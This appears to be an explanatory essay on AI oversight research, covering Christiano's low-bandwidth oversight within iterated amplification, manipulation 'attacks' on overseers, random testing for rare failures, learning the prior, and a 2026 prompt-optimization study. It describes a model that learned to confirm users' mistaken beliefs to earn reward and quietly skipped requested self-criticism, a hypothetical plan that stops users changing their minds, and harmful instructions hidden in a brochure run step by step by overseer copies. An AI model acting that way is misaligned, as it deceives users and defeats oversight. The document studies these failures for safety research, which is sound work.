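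Ministers have been unwilling to require testing of advanced AI more generally. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported in December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected such a law because acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas. This objection seems weaker for abuse imagery. Many countries already treat it as a crime, so a foreign company would find it harder to justify refusing a test. British testers could examine the company's model under the defence, but the company would need protection under its own country's law to run the same test at home.

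## A proposal to limit what the human overseer can see

A trained analyst can look at an illegal image and still judge it correctly, but being authorised to read a message doesn't protect the reader if the message would manipulate anyone. To prevent such manipulation, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed never showing a person, or a model that imitates the person, anything large enough to manipulate them. William Saunders later explained the proposal and called it *low-bandwidth oversight*.

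The idea belongs to *iterated amplification*, a scheme for training a model to answer harder questions than its human teacher could. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the basic loop. A person answers questions with a model's help, and the developer trains the model to imitate their joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the loop repeats. In the limit, the model should answer like a huge tree of people consulting one another.

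A model that simulates human judgment can inherit people's weaknesses. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls a series of messages an *attack* if it makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help. As with an ensemble of reward models, asking several copies of the same person helps against random lapses but not against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade them all.

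### Finding the cheapest fund

A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small fixed set. The limit applies to both the questions the overseer receives and the replies from other copies. Anything larger is represented by a *pointer*, a label such as [1] that one copy can pass to another without viewing the contents.

Suppose a user wants to know which of four investment funds has the lowest yearly fee. Each fund has a 500-word brochure full of sales talk.

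1. The first copy sees "Lowest fee: [1] or [2]?", where each pointer stands for two brochures. It passes each pair to a new copy.
2. Those copies ask others for the fee in each brochure.
3. Further copies check the brochures two words at a time. One sees "limited offer" and answers that this is not a fee. Another sees "fee 0.4%" and answers that it is.
4. Other copies compare the fees. One sees "0.4% or 1.2%?", another sees "0.9% or 2.5%?", and a third compares the two winners.

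An ordinary program splits the text and tracks the pointers. Each brochure has 499 pairs of neighbouring words, so the task takes about 2,000 small questions, and no copy reads the sales pitch.

With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and numbers, there are 25 million possible pairs. If copies can receive four kinds of question about each pair, there are 100 million possible inputs. A developer could in principle replace the overseer with a table that lists an answer for each input.

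### How small the set has to be

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10^8 inputs contains no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of sets of around 10^30. He was unsure where between those sizes attacks would begin to appear. Both numbers are guesses about a careful person who has heard about the known risks, and nobody has measured either one. Picking one input from a set of size N takes log₂ N bits, so these sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits.

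| Size of set | Bits | Words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | Pixels in 16 shades of grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 27 | 2 | 6 |
| 10^30 | 100 | 7 | 24 |

The table allows any combination of words. Ordinary English is more predictable, so a set of common phrases could include longer ones.

Christiano's own definition takes this into account. He imagines a person choosing questions at random by any method that is not malicious. If μ(Q) is the probability of choosing question Q, its complexity in bits is:

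k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 10^8 questions can each have a probability of at least 1 in 10^8. A set of that size can therefore hold every question with complexity up to log₂ 10^8, or about 27 bits.

Splitting a question helps only if the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano assumes that, half the time, the person chooses a larger question and then picks one of the N smaller questions that come up in answering it. For a smaller question Q′, this gives:

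μ(Q′) ≥ (sum of μ(Q) over all larger questions Q that lead to Q′) / 2N

For example, "When did it happen?" comes up both when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression and when they ask whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. With N = 16, a small question is simpler than the larger ones if more than 32 equally likely larger questions lead to it. An attack that needs a long argument should then never reach any copy in one piece.

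### What random checks can establish

With this limit, people can see every input in the set, so the overlap condition holds. Testers can draw inputs at random, collect human answers and compare them with the model's. They do not have to extrapolate from short inputs to long ones, because no copy receives a long one.

Suppose testers check 30,000 random inputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^30,000, which is 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A set of 10^8 inputs could still contain up to 10,000 bad ones.

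Christiano estimates that one person working full-time could generate about 200,000 test questions a year, at one every 30 seconds. The table uses the same speed for checking them.

| Random checks without an error | Work for one person | Bad inputs that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 8 weeks | up to 10,000 |
| 3 million | 15 years | up to about 100 |
| 95 million | 475 years | none |

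A large company could complete 475 years of work by hiring 475 people for a year. Checking everything in a set of 10^30 would take about 5 × 10^24 years of work.

If 10,000 bad inputs remained and the 2,000 questions in the fund task were drawn at random from the set, the chance of meeting at least one would be about 18%. But a fraudster who writes a brochure to fool the system does not choose words at random, and neither does a model trained to win the overseer's approval, since optimisation can move towards errors as it does with a reward model. Even random guessing would find one of the 10,000 after about 10,000 tries on average.

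Testers can search for errors too. Christiano suspects that a little deliberate selection would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If the figure were 100, finding no errors in 30,000 selected inputs would be about as strong evidence as finding none in 3 million random ones. This holds only if the testers' selection favours the kinds of attack that exist.

### Whether useful work survives

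Some human skills do not split into pieces. Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, about a translator who learned French from examples and cannot explain how they translate. If no copy of the translator reads a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the group may know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary.

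Hubinger raises a similar doubt about whether iterated amplification can reproduce flashes of insight. If hard problems need them and a tree of people cannot reproduce them, the method will be less capable than other AI. But iterated amplification could still compete if suitably trained people can always break a hard task into easier ones.

Christiano accepts that the group would lose some abilities. He hopes it could make up for them by learning to use outside sources, including human experts, if its remaining abilities are enough to build on. It is an open question whether they are.

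Dai thinks the loss would go well beyond translation, because working out what a request means and what would really help the person making it also depends on knowledge that people cannot spell out. Consulting an outside expert brings back the original problem, since showing the expert a whole case might expose them to manipulation, and showing them only a small piece might leave out information they need.

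The fund task shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the most expensive fund's brochure advertises a "first-year fee 0.1%", and the fee rises to 2.5% after that. One copy sees "fee 0.1%" and answers that it is a fee. Another answers that 0.1% is less than 0.4%. The group recommends the worst fund, although every copy answered its question correctly.

Random checks of the 10^8 inputs would not reveal this error, because they test individual answers and the error comes from how the group combines them. Testers could try the group on whole tasks, but only on those where someone can safely establish the right answer. A task with 2,000 small questions also allows up to 10^16,000 sequences of inputs, so testers would again have to extrapolate from a tiny sample.

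Splitting the message also makes the group a poor predictor of how a person would react to seeing all of it, because splitting is meant to prevent that reaction. The method is better suited to predicting a person's considered judgment, if the pieces contain enough information to reach one.

### Harm assembled from harmless pieces

Christiano gives an example in which the group causes harm although every copy means well. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour best serves those values. Both questions seem innocent, but together they make the group pursue an imperfect description as far as it can. If the description leaves out the user's wish to be able to change their mind, the best-scoring plan might prevent them from doing so.

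Christiano thinks this scheme can work only if the overseer understands which kinds of optimisation cause such trouble, and he considers that an unsolved theoretical problem. A harmful pattern could also spread through the group because it tends to make copies repeat it. He thinks applying the splitting procedure to groups as well as individuals would probably deal with this.

An attacker might also use the group as a computer. If the copies can carry out any set of instructions in small steps, they can carry out harmful instructions hidden in a brochure. Each copy would do something trivial, such as comparing two symbols, without seeing enough of the instructions to object. Someone reading the whole brochure might notice the strange instructions. Limiting what each copy sees can therefore protect the copies while making the group easier to attack.

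### Competing with overseers who see everything

Saunders contrasts this proposal with a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever seems relevant. That person can use common sense and would probably spot the first-year fee. Developers could also build a version of this system with existing methods. However, one message could corrupt a copy, which could then pass the message on to others.

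A company using low-bandwidth oversight would run about 2,000 small questions, while a competitor's model would read the four brochures directly. The competitor's answer would usually be cheaper and better. Few customers would accept that disadvantage for everyday tasks, so the approach makes most sense where a single successful manipulation would do extreme harm. Even then, a company would first need evidence that the group can do the work.

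### Judging explanations instead of cases

In 2020 Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, in which people judge a general explanation instead of working out each difficult case unaided. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano, illustrates a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with many white pixels in the lower half" fit the existing labels equally well, so a neural network might learn either rule.

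The method searches for the explanation Z with the highest score:

score(Z) = log P(Z) + sum over labelled cases of log P(label | case, Z)

The first term is how plausible people find the explanation before they see the labels. The second is how well the explanation predicts the labels, as judged by people who assume it is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because the search needs far more judgments than people could provide.

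Suppose the second term is −50 for both explanations. If people give the wolf-like dog a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white pixels 1 in 10,000, the scores are −54.6 and −59.2, using natural logarithms, so the wolf-like dog scores higher. People then use that explanation to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a model learns from their labels. Since the sample comes from the new photographs, the model does not have to generalise from snow to grass.

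That last step is a problem with withheld inputs because people still have to look at the new cases. A developer could ask people to approve a general statement, such as "People regret investments they made because of an invented deadline", and let a model apply it to messages that nobody may read. This would avoid exposing anyone, but the developer could not check directly whether the model had applied the statement correctly.

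Even when people can label a sample of the new cases, the sample can miss rare failures. The explanation also has to contain what the model has learned in a form people can understand. Describing a husky in words is fairly easy, but explaining how proteins fold could be much harder. One alternative is to let people inspect a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. For example, they could reject a note that called one part a "husky detector" if they saw that the part responded to snow and ignored ears and fur.

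In a comment on *Notes on learning the prior*, Geoffrey Irving described two ways such a scheme might still be safe. Either the readable explanation captures enough that what it misses falls within the safety margin, or developers find a way to make the model act only on the readable part.

### Later revisions and a related experiment

Christiano later concluded that the splitting procedure could not work on its own, but still found the basic approach plausible. In a November 2021 reply to *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*, he wrote that models trained with iterated amplification probably had limited capabilities. The tree of questions could be arbitrarily large compared with the human overseer, but the models' abilities seemed to limit its useful size. These problems had motivated learning the prior, which he said did not handle every case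 either.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has since looked for ways to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal workings. One of ARC's rules is never to assume that a model's average error is low just because its error was low on 100 random inputs. Such methods might find rare failures that sampling misses, but someone would still have to decide which answer counts as a failure for a withheld message.

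The closest experiment to learning the prior is *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a model's written instructions to earn more reward, instead of changing the model's internal numbers. They did this in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model earned more by agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice in the past.

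The resulting instructions told the model to check a user's history, confirm the suspicions of users who followed advice without question, and correct users who consulted professionals. A person could spot this strategy in the instructions without reading any conversations. When another language model deleted the passages that described exploiting the flaw, the original model exploited it less often and performed better on the intended task.

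In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. In a few cases, phrases left over after the deletions still led the model to exploit the flaw. The instructions also may not mention a bad habit the model had before optimisation. In an early version of one setting, the model was already leaving out the self-criticism it had been asked for, so the instructions did not need to include that strategy.
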